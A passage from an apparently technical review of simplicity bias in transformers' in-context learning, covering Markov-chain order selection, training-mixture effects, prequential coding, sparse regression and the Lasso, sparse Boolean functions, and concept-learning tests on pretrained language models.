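ln p(X | order s) ≈ ln p(X | best-fitting chain of order s) − (Vˢ(V − 1) ÷ 2) ln T

The first term is the fit, and the second is a penalty of ½ ln T for each of the Vˢ(V − 1) free parameters. Roughly, T observations narrow a parameter to a range proportional to 1/√T, so only about that share of its possible values fits the data well. Averaging over all the values therefore lowers the log probability by about ln √T, which is ½ ln T.

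For V = 3 and T = 300, ln T is 5.70, and an order-1 sequence gives these figures in nats (units of natural logarithm, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7):

| | Order 1 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 6 | 54 |
| Penalty | 17 | 154 |
| Expected gain in fit over order 1 | 0 | 24 |

The gain of 24 nats is pure overfitting. The best-fitting order-3 chain can fit chance patterns in the sequence. By a standard result in statistics, each unnecessary parameter improves the fit by half a nat on average, so 48 extra parameters improve it by an average of 24 nats. The extra penalty is 137 nats, so order 1 scores better by about 113 nats under the formula.

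If the sequence comes from an order-3 chain, the gain in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with ln T, so a long enough sequence favors order 3.

The approximation is rough at this length, though. Deora and colleagues state it for T much larger than the order of the chain, and 300 is much larger than 3, but there are 27 order-3 rows to learn and each triple comes up only about 11 times. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) points out that when the rows are independent, observing one context gives no information about the others. The formula penalizes each parameter by ½ ln 300 ≈ 2.9 nats, but 11 observations cannot determine a parameter that precisely, and ½ ln 11 ≈ 1.2 would be closer. The formula also leaves out terms that do not grow with T, which matter when the counts are small.

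In this case the average has an exact formula. If the three symbols follow a context a, b and c times, and all rows are equally likely beforehand, that row contributes a factor of 2 × a! b! c! ÷ (a + b + c + 2)!. Suppose all three symbols are always equally likely and each triple appears 11 times. The exact calculation then favours order 1 by about 13 nats on average rather than 113. That is still odds of more than 400,000 to one, so the conclusion holds.

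On order-3 data, the approximation can select the wrong class. For a typical order-3 chain from this training mixture, order 3 improves the fit by roughly 90 nats over 300 symbols, which is less than the 137-nat difference in penalties, so the approximation would select order 1. The exact average favours order 3 by around 30 nats, and the trained transformer did use tetragram statistics. The approximation helps explain why transformers prefer the simpler class, but it is a poor guide to when the data should override that preference.

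Deora and colleagues also tested the idea on small probabilistic grammars, where the calculation is easier. The test texts consisted of two-letter strings, each followed by an end marker. The complex grammar allows ab, ba, aa and bb, each with its own probability, and the simple grammar allows only ab and ba. A text without aa or bb fits both grammars, since the complex one could give those strings very low probabilities. The disambiguating query is the second letter of a new string that begins with a, because the simple grammar allows only b there.

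If the two grammars are equally common in training, n strings without a double letter favour the simple one by odds of (n + 2)(n + 3) ÷ 6 to one. After 16 strings, about as many as fit in the 50-symbol contexts used for training, the odds are 57 to one. The trained transformer's probabilities closely matched the simple grammar on texts without double letters and were closer to the complex grammar on texts with them. The transformer did worse with very short contexts, where the odds are also much weaker, at two to one after a single string.

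### What the training mixture contributes

The calculations above depend on the simple class having a share of its own in the training mixture. Deora and colleagues removed it by training transformers only on order-3 chains, or only on order-2 chains. On order-1 sequences, these models did not follow the bigram statistics. They kept using the statistics of the order on which they were trained. (A parallel experiment with linear regression had the same result.)

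This is what an ideal predictor would do. When an experimenter draws all 27 rows independently, the nine rows ending in the same symbol have zero probability of being identical, so order-1 chains have no prior weight as a group, even though the class includes them. The result is strong evidence against the idea that transformers prefer simple explanations regardless of their training, because the loss function was the same in both experiments and the preference appeared only with the mixture.

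Transformers trained only on a simple class of functions can also keep using it long after the data have ruled it out. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of values from two independent Markov chains. They then shuffled the symbols so that the independence no longer held. A single chain over all 64 symbols, the more flexible explanation, would have fitted the new sequences much better, but the transformers still behaved as if there were two independent chains. After 1,024 symbols, their excess loss was 2.309 bits per symbol, almost the same as the 2.299 bits of an ideal predictor restricted to the training family.

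Orders missing from the mixture are a harder case. Deora and colleagues tested their model for orders 1 and 3 on sequences of orders 2 and 4. On order 4 it used tetragram statistics, the most detailed it had learned. On order 2 it avoided bigram statistics but was almost equally close to trigram and tetragram ones. This could mean that the model partly adapted to an order it had never seen, but smoothing could also explain it. An ideal predictor for this mixture adds one to each count, so eight occurrences out of 11 give a probability of 9 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.64, compared with 0.73 from raw tetragram statistics. A model that did this would also fall some distance from the raw tetragram statistics, so comparing it with raw statistics doesn't show which explanation is right.

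The shares of the two classes in the training data have a fairly small effect on which class the ideal predictor prefers. If order-1 chains make up only 10% of the training sequences, the predictor's odds shift towards order 3 by a factor of 9, or 2.2 nats, which is small compared with an advantage of 13 nats for order 1. In line with this, Deora and colleagues found that their transformers learned to use bigram statistics on order-1 data even when such data was a small part of the mixture.

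At the other end, the trained models departed from the ideal. As the share of order-1 sequences rose towards 90%, the models had more trouble learning tetragram statistics and tended to make bigram-like predictions instead. The ideal odds again shift by only 2.2 nats, which is far too little to explain this. Larger training batches, which contain more order-3 sequences at each step, reduced the problem. An unbalanced mixture can therefore also make models prefer the simpler class by making the complex class hard to learn.

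Sometimes the mixture determines the preference almost by itself. Panwar and colleagues showed this with Fourier series, which are sums of waves of different frequencies. Their functions had one input and up to ten frequencies. As with the +3 and −3 classes, they worked back from the transformer's predictions to the function it had inferred, here by breaking the predicted curve down into waves. Low-frequency curves are smoother, so a preference for them is a kind of simplicity bias. They trained transformers on three different distributions:

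| Training functions | Preference with few demonstrations |
|---|---|
| One class, with random weights on all ten frequencies | None |
| Ten nested classes in equal shares, with frequencies 1 to M for M = 1 to 10 | Low frequencies |
| Five nested classes, with frequencies m to 5 for m = 1 to 5 | High frequencies |

In the second case, the classes had equal shares but the frequencies did not, since frequency 1 occurs in all ten classes and frequency 10 in only one. The preference was already clear with two demonstrations. Even the smallest class has three weights and can fit any two points exactly, so the demonstrations had given little evidence against the larger classes. At this stage, the preference mostly reflects how common each frequency was in training. The preference reversed in the third mixture, where frequency 5 occurs in every class and frequency 1 in only one.

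Panwar and colleagues conclude that transformers "do not add any extra inductive bias of their own". That fits what their trained models did, but it fits less well with how hard the models were to train. Training converged much more slowly on the high-frequency mixture than on the low-frequency one, and the transformer failed to learn a version with ten frequencies instead of five. If transformers had no bias, one mixture should not be so much harder to learn than its mirror image. The bias may affect which mixtures a transformer can learn, even if its preferences after training reflect the mixture.

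Limited capacity doesn't always push a model towards simplicity, either. In another of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, 16 symbols again stood for pairs of values from two independent chains, but the code that matched pairs to symbols changed with every sequence. The simple explanation has 58 free parameters plus the code, while the flexible one, a single chain over 16 symbols, has 240. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had an excess loss of about 0.14 bits, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of an ideal predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040, close to the 0.038 of an ideal predictor that is given the pair structure and infers the code. The smaller models missed the simple explanation, despite its fewer parameters, because it was harder to find.

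Nothing in the mixture argument is specific to transformers, so it should apply to any network that learns the mixture well enough. Deora and colleagues tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The LSTMs' preference was weaker, and they needed considerably more capacity than transformers to pick the right order consistently.

### Next-token loss as a cost of compression

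Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, make a more general argument. They claim that training on next-token loss in itself pushes a model to find simple explanations of its context. The argument has four steps:

1. The best compression of a large dataset first describes the process that generated it and then encodes the data with the help of that description. The total length is the complexity of the process plus the negative log probability of the data. A learner that minimised this total would follow Occam's razor exactly, but no algorithm can compute the complexity term.
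2. Prequential coding compresses data without computing it. A learner trains on the first item and uses the result to encode the second, trains on the first two to encode the third, and so on. The total length is the sum of −log₂ p(next item | earlier items). It tends to be short when the underlying pattern is simple, because the learner then predicts well after only a few items.
3. A learner could achieve a short code for one dataset by memorising it. The objective must therefore be a short code on average over many datasets from different tasks.
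4. A sequence model is such a learner, and its activations hold what it has learned from the context. Its next-token loss, summed over the sequence, is exactly the prequential code length.

The fourth step is an identity, so it is hard to dispute. For an ideal predictor, the code length is also the quantity that decided between the two hypotheses about the coins. If the coins share a bias, the predicted probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 20/21. The product of these probabilities is 1/21, which gives a code length of 4.4 bits. If each coin has its own bias, the prediction has to start again at 1/2 for the second coin, and the total code length is 6.9 bits. The complexity penalty is the extra 2.5 bits, which come from learning the same bias twice.

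Elmoznino and colleagues tested the argument by training transformers of the same design in two ways. Some learned to predict new items, as usual. Others learned to predict items already in their context, which rewards a good fit to past data but not simplicity. On unseen tasks with short contexts, the transformers trained to predict new items generalised better. Given 15 noisy points from a line or a cubic curve, they found curves close to the true one, while the others fitted polynomials of needlessly high degree. With long contexts, the two groups performed equally well.

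The second and third steps are the weaker ones. The prequential code bounds the complexity of the data only if the length of the learner's description is also counted, and a transformer's description could be very long. Elmoznino and colleagues expect training on many tasks to keep the learner simple, but do not prove that it does. They also say that the learner this training produces is not identical to the ideal Occam learner in step 1. A code that is short on average over the training tasks is not guaranteed to be short on a new task. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, GPT-4 predicted worse than a baseline that ignored the guesses and used only how often each answer had occurred.

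The argument therefore doesn't settle which of two hypotheses a transformer will prefer when both fit the demonstrations equally well. The transformers trained only on order-3 chains minimised the same loss as the others but showed no preference for order 1. The transformer trained on the high-frequency mixture also minimised a prediction loss, and it preferred the less smooth curves. The loss rewards quick learning on the training tasks. The hypotheses that allow this are "simple" in the theory's sense, but they need not have the fewest parameters or the smoothest curves. Predicting the transformer's preference still requires knowing how much weight each hypothesis has under the training mixture.

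The control experiment supports only the narrower claim that a model trained to predict unseen items learns to discount hypotheses that merely fit the items it has seen. This explains why trained transformers don't simply choose the most flexible class of functions available.

### Simplicity from the network itself

There is good evidence that neural networks favour simple functions even before training. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks that compute Boolean functions of seven bits. Seven bits give 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, measured by how well its list of outputs could be compressed.

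They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit. A learner without a preference did no better than chance on the other 64, as the counting argument predicts. The networks did much better when the target function was simple. To check that their bias toward simple functions was responsible, they weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. Those networks generalised significantly worse on simple targets, even though their simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Complex functions are so numerous that even a slightly weaker bias makes a network much more likely to learn one of them.

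The training data cannot explain this bias, which comes from the architecture. But these networks learned by changing their weights, whereas a transformer learning in context represents the hypothesis only in its activations. A transformer with random weights does not learn in context, so if the bias affects in-context learning, it must do so during training, by influencing which in-context learning procedure the transformer acquires.

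According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, networks learn simple statistics of their data before more complicated ones, and language models early in training approximate the frequencies of short word sequences. Panwar and colleagues also saw an order of learning in noisy linear regression. When trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks, their transformer at first handled all linear functions equally well, and later lost some of this ability as it specialised in the training tasks. They speculate that the smooth distribution over all linear functions is simpler to learn than a long list of particular ones. If training stopped early, the model would therefore still favour the smooth distribution, although the ideal predictor for its training data would use the list.

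*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats ordinary supervised training as compressing both the model and the data, and shows that, under this view, the preferred feature also changes with the amount of training data. The same trade-off between fit and complexity determines which Markov chain is preferred within a single prompt, but this theory concerns training examples that change the weights.

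Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, question whether training on simple tasks teaches a preference for simplicity. They trained LSTMs on a collection of 5,000 artificial languages, favoring simple languages in some runs and complex ones in others, to find starting weights from which a network can learn a new language from little data. Both kinds of training helped compared with none, with no clear difference between them. Training on one well-chosen language, such as strings with equal numbers of a, b and c in that order, helped at least as much. They attribute the benefit to useful mechanisms the networks acquired, such as counters, and they found no benefit in a related type of network that cannot count.

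If that result carried over to in-context learning, it would undermine the link between training mixture and preference. It may not, because Goodale and colleagues trained the weights further on each new language instead of testing in-context learning. They also point out that the starting weights are not guaranteed to encode the distribution of the training languages. Next-token training on whole sequences differs here, because its best solution is the average over the training mixture. Still, their study is a good reason not to infer a simplicity prior just because a network trained on simple tasks then learns new ones well.

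*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to a direct test, using pretrained models that forecast the next values in a series of numbers. Given the same context with a simple and a complex continuation, the larger model assigned the higher probability to the simple one more often than the smaller models did. The comparison varied model size but not the training mixture, so the larger model may have a stronger bias of its own toward simplicity, or it may just have learned more accurately that simple continuations were common in its training data.

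## When trained transformers prefer sparse weights

When a linear function has d input coordinates and the prompt has fewer than d demonstrations, infinitely many weight vectors fit exactly. A learner can choose among them by preferring a sparse function, which has only a few active coordinates (those with non-zero weights). This differs from choosing the order of a Markov chain because the active coordinates usually change from one function to the next, so the learner has to find both which coordinates are active and their weights.

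### Three ways to choose the weights

The minimum-norm solution is the shortest weight vector that fits, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The sparsest solution has the fewest non-zero weights. The Lasso, a standard method in statistics, minimises

½ Σ (y − w·x)² + α(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

where the first sum runs over the demonstrations and α sets the strength of the penalty. With a very small α, the Lasso fits the demonstrations almost exactly, and of the weights that fit it takes those with the smallest sum of absolute values.

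Suppose the only demonstration is x = (1, 2) with output 2. All weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit, including these three pairs:

| Solution | Weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| First coordinate only | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Lasso with a tiny penalty picks (0, 1). Counting non-zero weights can't decide between (2, 0) and (0, 1), since each has one.

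A small change to (0, 1) shows why minimising the sum of absolute values produces zeros and minimising the sum of squares does not. If the first weight rises to 0.2, the second can fall to 0.9. This lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.85, so the minimum-norm solution has a nonzero first weight, but it raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.1, so the Lasso leaves the first weight at zero.

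Each method suits a different prior. The minimum-norm solution suits a Gaussian prior. The Lasso corresponds to a Laplace prior, whose density for each weight is proportional to exp(−|w|/b) and peaks sharply at zero. Adding the negative logarithm of this prior to that of Gaussian noise gives the Lasso's formula, so the Lasso finds the most probable weights rather than the average weights. With b = 1, the average over all the weights that fit the example predicts 0.58 for the query (1, 0), while the Lasso predicts about 0. The sparsest solution suits a prior with few active coordinates when the outputs have no noise.

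Under a sparse prior, exactly one of the two coordinates is active, each is equally likely to be the active one, and its weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the first coordinate is active, its weight must be 2, which has a relative density of exp(−2²/2) ≈ 0.135. If the second is active, its weight must be 1, which has a relative density of exp(−1²/2) ≈ 0.607. We halve this second density to about 0.303 because multiplying the weight by 2 spreads the outputs over twice the range. The posterior probability that the first coordinate is active is therefore 0.135 ÷ (0.135 + 0.303) ≈ 0.31, and the posterior mean prediction for the query is 0.31 × 2 ≈ 0.62.

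The average weights are (0.62, 0.69), both nonzero, although every function under this prior has a zero weight. A model whose implied weights look dense after a short prompt may therefore still have a sparse prior. Averaging also gives the lowest expected error of the three options here. For a query with two standard normal coordinates, the expected squared error is 1.07 for the posterior mean, 1.13 for the minimum-norm solution and 1.54 for (0, 1). With so little data, picking one sparse function gives a larger expected error than ignoring sparsity, even when the true function is sparse.

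### Transformers trained on sparse functions

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on functions of 20 coordinates, of which three, chosen at random for each function, had non-zero weights. They compared its errors with the Lasso's, on a scale where always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The last two rows below come from calculation and not from their experiment:

| | 5 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations |
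|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Lasso | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Minimum norm, expected | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Ideal predictor for this training distribution | 0 | 0 |

The minimum-norm solution recovers only the part of the true weight vector that lies in the span of the demonstrated inputs. With five random inputs in 20 dimensions, that part accounts for a quarter of the vector's squared length on average, which leaves an error of 0.75.

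The transformer clearly did better than this, so it had learned to exploit sparsity. Its small lead over the Lasso at five demonstrations means less, because Garg and colleagues used the same Lasso penalty for all prompt lengths. They chose the best of five values at ten demonstrations, and another value might have worked better with only five demonstrations.

The transformer trained on dense functions stayed close to the minimum-norm solution instead. For a linear function, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query is the weight vector. Averaged over 1,280 prompts, the transformer's gradient pointed almost exactly in the direction of the minimum-norm solution at every prompt length. The two transformers had the same architecture and loss, so the preference for sparse weights must come from the training functions.

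The zeros in the last row of the table show how far the sparse transformer was from ideal. There are 1,140 ways to choose three coordinates out of 20, and with three demonstrations, each set can fit exactly. Because the outputs have no noise, a fourth demonstration rules out all the wrong sets with probability 1. Only one function in the training class then fits, so an ideal predictor makes no errors. Rounding might make the sets hard to tell apart at four or five demonstrations, but hardly at ten.

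The transformer's remaining error is therefore not due to ambiguity among the functions it was trained on. Panwar and colleagues found near-perfect averaging over two classes of linear functions, where the ideal prediction takes little computation. Here, computing the ideal prediction directly means checking up to 1,140 sets of coordinates, and the transformer seems to have learned a method that takes less computation. Its errors are much like the Lasso's, but that doesn't show that it computes the Lasso.

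### How layers could compute a sparse fit

The Lasso generally has no closed-form solution, but repeating a few simple steps can find one. Each round of iterative soft thresholding adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the demonstrations, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount. Any weight that would cross zero is set to zero.

For the demonstration x = (1, 2) with output 2, the correction adds x(y − w·x) ÷ 5 to the weights, where 5 is the squared length of x. With a penalty of α = 1, the shrinkage is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Starting from (0, 0), the first four rounds give:

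| Round | After correction | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.40, 0.80) | (0.20, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.32, 0.84) | (0.12, 0.64) |
| 3 | (0.24, 0.88) | (0.04, 0.68) |
| 4 | (0.16, 0.92) | (0, 0.72) |

The first correction gives the minimum-norm solution, and repeated shrinkage then reduces the first coordinate to zero. Further rounds approach (0, 0.75), the exact Lasso solution for this penalty. A smaller penalty would give a solution closer to (0, 1).

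A transformer can carry out steps like these layer by layer. Bai and colleagues prove that weights exist with which a transformer approximates the Lasso using at most two attention heads per layer. Their proof replaces the usual softmax in the attention heads with the ReLU, a simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero. The number of layers is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted gap from the minimum of the Lasso's objective, so a gap ten times smaller takes about ten times as many layers.

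They also show that with N noisy demonstrations and s of d coordinates active, a sparse learner's error beyond the unavoidable noise shrinks in proportion to (s log d) / N, compared with d / N for least squares without sparsity. Irrelevant coordinates therefore add little to the sparse learner's error, since going from a thousand coordinates to a million only doubles log d.

*On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that needs fewer layers. Training can tune the steps to the kind of problem the transformer will be given, so each layer has its own learned threshold and a learned matrix that adjusts the correction. Four attention heads per layer make the correction, and the feedforward part does the shrinking. The error falls exponentially with the number of layers, so making it ten times smaller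 takes a fixed number of extra layers.

This guarantee requires a minimum number of demonstrations. For three active coordinates out of 20, the stated minimum is at least 3,300 divided by an unspecified constant, so the theorem probably doesn't cover prompts with ten demonstrations.

Both proofs show that suitable network weights exist, but not that training finds them. Liu and colleagues trained two transformers in Garg's setting of three active coordinates out of 20, with ten demonstrations. The small one had 12 layers with four heads each, and the larger one was of the GPT-2 type. Both predicted better than 12 rounds of the algorithm in the construction, and that algorithm beat ordinary soft thresholding. The result fits the idea that transformers learn some kind of tuned steps. But the small transformer did better than the algorithm that was supposed to describe it, so the construction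 is at best a partial account. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers trained the algorithm to recover the weights and the transformers to predict outputs.

Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, switched off one attention head at a time in trained transformers and measured how much worse the predictions became. The functions being predicted had 16 coordinates, at most four of them active, and noisy outputs. No head stood out in the first layer, but in each later layer one head mattered more than the others.

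They next kept only the most important head in each later layer and trained the reduced model a little further. It performed almost as well as the original at every layer. This shows that one head per later layer is enough, but because of the extra training, it doesn't rule out that the original used the others.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the first layer prepares the data and the later layers run simple optimisation steps on the result. The first layer could estimate how strongly each coordinate is associated with the output and give more weight to those that seem to matter. This hypothesis accounts for a difference between the layers that neither construction predicts, since both use the same few heads throughout.

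### Half the coordinates against all of them

Deora and colleagues trained a transformer on dense and sparse linear functions. Half of the training functions used all d coordinates, and the other half used only the first d/2. The weights were standard normal in both classes. They tested the transformer on new functions from each class, for d = 10 and d = 20.

The relevant prompts come from the smaller class and contain at least d/2 but fewer than d demonstrations. A weight vector that uses only the first half of the coordinates fits these demonstrations exactly, but so do infinitely many that use all the coordinates. The transformer's predictions were much closer to the least-squares solution restricted to the first half than to the minimum-norm solution over all coordinates. When the function came from the larger class, the predictions matched the minimum-norm solution.

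Training began with functions of few coordinates and gradually increased the number, which might itself have taught the model to prefer functions that use few. Deora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without this schedule. The transformer still reached the restricted solution, but took substantially longer.

The result is weaker evidence for a sparsity preference than it looks, because the smaller class always uses the same coordinates. The transformer can learn during training that the second half is sometimes irrelevant. A function that used only the second half would be just as sparse, but the smaller class doesn't contain it, and an ideal predictor would treat it like any other dense function. The experiment tests a preference for a known set of coordinates. By contrast, the transformer in Garg and colleagues' experiments had to find the active coordinates anew in every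 prompt.

Transformers learn this sort of regularity. When Liu and colleagues restricted the three active coordinates to the first ten in training and testing, both of their transformers improved markedly, while most other methods barely changed. The exception was a version of their algorithm modified to ignore the last ten coordinates. Its error fell to about 0.07, just over a tenth of its previous value and close to the small transformer's.

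A second limitation is that the prompt is ambiguous only in the sense that functions in both classes fit it. With more than d/2 noiseless demonstrations, a fit by the smaller class is practically conclusive evidence for that class. For example, suppose d = 4 and the smaller class uses only the first two coordinates. Two demonstrations determine the two weights, which must then also give the third demonstration's output exactly. A function drawn from the larger class would pass this check with probability zero.

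Deora and colleagues derive a large but finite advantage for the smaller class here, though the exact odds in its favor are infinite. They compare a probability density over d/2 dimensions with one over as many dimensions as there are demonstrations, and such a ratio changes with the units used to measure the outputs.

Shorter prompts would be a better test of how strong the preference is. For d = 20 and functions from the smaller class, the average advantage of that class for an ideal predictor is:

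| Demonstrations | Average advantage in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 11 or more | infinite |

With up to ten demonstrations, both classes can fit any outputs, and the smaller class is favored only by the kind of Occam penalty that applies to Markov chains. Adding noise to the outputs would also help by keeping the odds finite on longer prompts.

### Sparse Boolean functions

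Boolean functions can also be sparse. A function is called a k-junta if it depends on at most k of its input bits. Examples include sparse disjunctions, such as "bit 4 is 1 or bit 17 is 0", and sparse parities, which output 1 when an odd number of the bits they depend on are 1.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained transformers from scratch on many classes of Boolean functions, one class at a time, with a new function in every prompt. The table gives the accuracy on the last input of the prompt. For comparison, it includes a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies labels from the most similar demonstrations, and an ordinary feedforward network that the researchers trained on the demonstrations of a single function:

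| Function class | Demonstrations | Transformer | Nearest neighbour | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctions of up to 3 out of 50 bits | 69 | 99.9% | 71.7% | 91.2% |
| Parities of 2 out of 10 bits | 139 | 53.7% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| Parities of 3 out of 20 bits | 139 | 49.1% | 55.3% | 50.2% |

The transformer learned sparse disjunctions almost perfectly but did little or no better than chance on sparse parities. The number of hypotheses doesn't explain the difference, since there are more than 100,000 sparse disjunctions of 50 bits but only 45 parities of two bits out of ten. Each random demonstration rules out about half of the wrong parities, so ten are usually enough to identify the right one. Four other architectures, including LSTMs, also did well on sparse disjunctions and stayed near chance on parities.

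One difference between parities and disjunctions is that a single bit carries no information about a parity. If the label is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, then half of the inputs have label 1 whether the first bit is 0 or 1. In a disjunction, each active bit makes one of the labels more likely. A method that starts by measuring how strongly each coordinate correlates with the output, as Chen and colleagues propose for the first layer, would therefore find the active bits of a disjunction but not those of a parity.

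Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest a related measure, the average correlation between two functions from the same class. On a scale from 0 to 100, it is 77.1 for sparse disjunctions and 0.08 for two-bit parities, and accuracy tends to be lower for classes with lower correlation. But correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer reached 86.4% accuracy on integer halfspaces, which give the sign of a weighted sum of bits and have an average correlation of only 0.1.

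The parity failure occurred during training. The gradients, which determine how training changes the network's weights, fell close to zero after a few iterations, and the loss stopped improving. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave the exact reason open. The transformer never learned a procedure for learning parities from a prompt, so its chance-level answers do not reflect a preference for another hypothesis.

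A sparsity bias in how a network learns through its weights is separate from one in how it learns in context. The feedforward network, trained on one two-bit parity, got every test input right from the same number of demonstrations. Any preference that helped it came from its architecture and gradient descent. Yet training on many prompts with such parities did not teach the transformer to find them in context.

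Trained transformers can also do better than feedforward networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues used teaching sequences, which are short sets of demonstrations that fit exactly one function in a class. For a conjunction of k conditions, such as "bit 2 is 1 and bit 6 is 0", k + 2 demonstrations are enough. Transformers trained on prompts that began with such sequences were almost perfect on the inputs that followed, but feedforward networks trained on the same few demonstrations were not. The sequence singles out one function only among conjunctions, and a new network has not been trained to favor conjunctions, so the demonstrations are still ambiguous for it.

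A transformer also learned sparse parities, with near-perfect accuracy, when every prompt began with a teaching sequence. The sequence has one demonstration for each active bit, in which that bit is 1 and all the others are 0. This makes the task much easier, because the demonstrations directly reveal which bits are active. The result shows that a transformer can compute a sparse parity when the prompt identifies the active bits, and that the difficulty lies in learning to find those bits from random inputs.

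A transformer trained only on ordinary prompts for conjunctions made poor use of teaching sequences, which are sets of demonstrations that only one conjunction fits. It needed further demonstrations before it predicted accurately, whereas an ideal predictor for its training distribution would have needed none. A single transformer trained on an equal mixture of prompts with and without teaching sequences did nearly as well as possible on both kinds of prompt.

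## Simple rules and smooth curves in pretrained language models

The evidence that pretrained language models favour simple hypotheses comes from their answers to prompts, since there is no known training mixture from which to calculate the ideal preference. Much of this evidence shows only that models learn simple concepts from demonstrations more accurately than complex ones. Separate tests are needed to show that a model follows the simpler concept when a simple and a complex one fit the demonstrations equally well.

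### Ease of learning

Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, used a made-up word, "bnik", to measure how easily models learn concepts. Each prompt contains twenty examples, ten with the answer yes and ten with the answer no, followed by a new case for the model to answer. In one example, Alice has 3 of 10 apples, and the answer to whether she has "bnik of the apples" is no. In another, she has 10 of 15, and the answer is yes.

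The hidden concept is a rule about two numbers, the total n and Alice's share x. Its complexity is the number of operators in the shortest formula that expresses it. The formulas can use comparisons, "and", "or", and multiplication of the total by one of nine fractions:

| Concept | Formula | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | x < 5 | 1 |
| More than half | x > ½ × n | 2 |
| Between 5 and 10 | (x > 5) and (10 > x) | 3 |

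The researchers drew 18 concepts at random for each level of complexity, from one to five operators. They tested two sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. Average accuracy fell with complexity in all four models. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 83% on one-operator concepts to 66% on five-operator concepts, and Qwen2-72B dropped from 90% to 74%. The correlation between complexity and accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96.

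Those correlations look stronger than they are. Each is based on only five points, the average accuracy at each level, and averaging hides the spread among the 18 concepts within a level. For Qwen2-72B, the correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). All the prompts used the same template. Still, a drop of 16 or 17 points is sizeable, and it appeared in models from two companies.

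A learner with no notion of formulas could produce the same pattern. Suppose it copies the answer from the example in which Alice's share is closest to her share in the query. It makes mistakes only near a boundary, where the correct answer changes between yes and no. With twenty examples spread at random over the range, each boundary lowers its accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on average. "Fewer than 50" has one boundary, while "between 30 and 60, or more than 80" has three and takes five operators. This learner is therefore less accurate on the longer formula.

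The drop could still partly reflect a preference for simple concepts. Twenty examples rarely single out one concept among all those the language can express, so a model with this preference would often follow a simpler concept that fits the examples, and lose accuracy. Wang and colleagues discarded complex concepts that agreed with a simpler one on nearly every input, since a model could score well on those without having learned them. This makes the accuracies easier to interpret, but they don't show which rule produced the errors. Identifying it would require comparing the wrong answers with the simpler concepts that fit each prompt.

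### Simple in which language?

The complexity of a concept depends on the operators the experimenter allows. In the language of the "bnik" study, "an even number of apples" requires a long string of equalities joined by "or", though hardly anyone would call the idea complex. Adding a divisibility operator would make the expression short.

Which of two concepts is simpler can depend on the operators in the language used to describe them. The majority of three bits is 1 when at least two of them are 1, and their parity is 1 when an odd number of them are. With only "and", "or" and "not", majority takes four operators and parity takes at least eight. If the language also has "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, parity takes only two operators and majority takes more than two. A model that learned majority but not parity would therefore seem to favour simplicity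 in the first language and complexity in the second.

Steinert-Threlkeld, who worked on the "bnik" study, discusses this problem in a later article, *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026). The article gives figures for 65,536 Boolean categories, the number of Boolean functions of four bits. A language with nine operators expresses every category in at most eight symbols. With "not both" as the only operator, some categories need sixteen symbols, and with just "or" and "not", some need 35. Inferring the right language from a learner's behaviour is hard, and in simulations the article cites, it worked in well under 1% of experiments.

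Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every length by at most a fixed constant, which makes the measure look more neutral, but that constant can exceed the differences between short rules. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also note that different ways of encoding concepts as strings of bits can rank the same concepts differently.

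They propose ease of learning as a better measure. In their experiments, neural networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", and the ranking of such concepts by difficulty was largely the same for LSTMs and transformers. They concede that no ranking can hold for all learners over all possible concepts, but conjecture that one does hold for all learners over the meanings human languages use.

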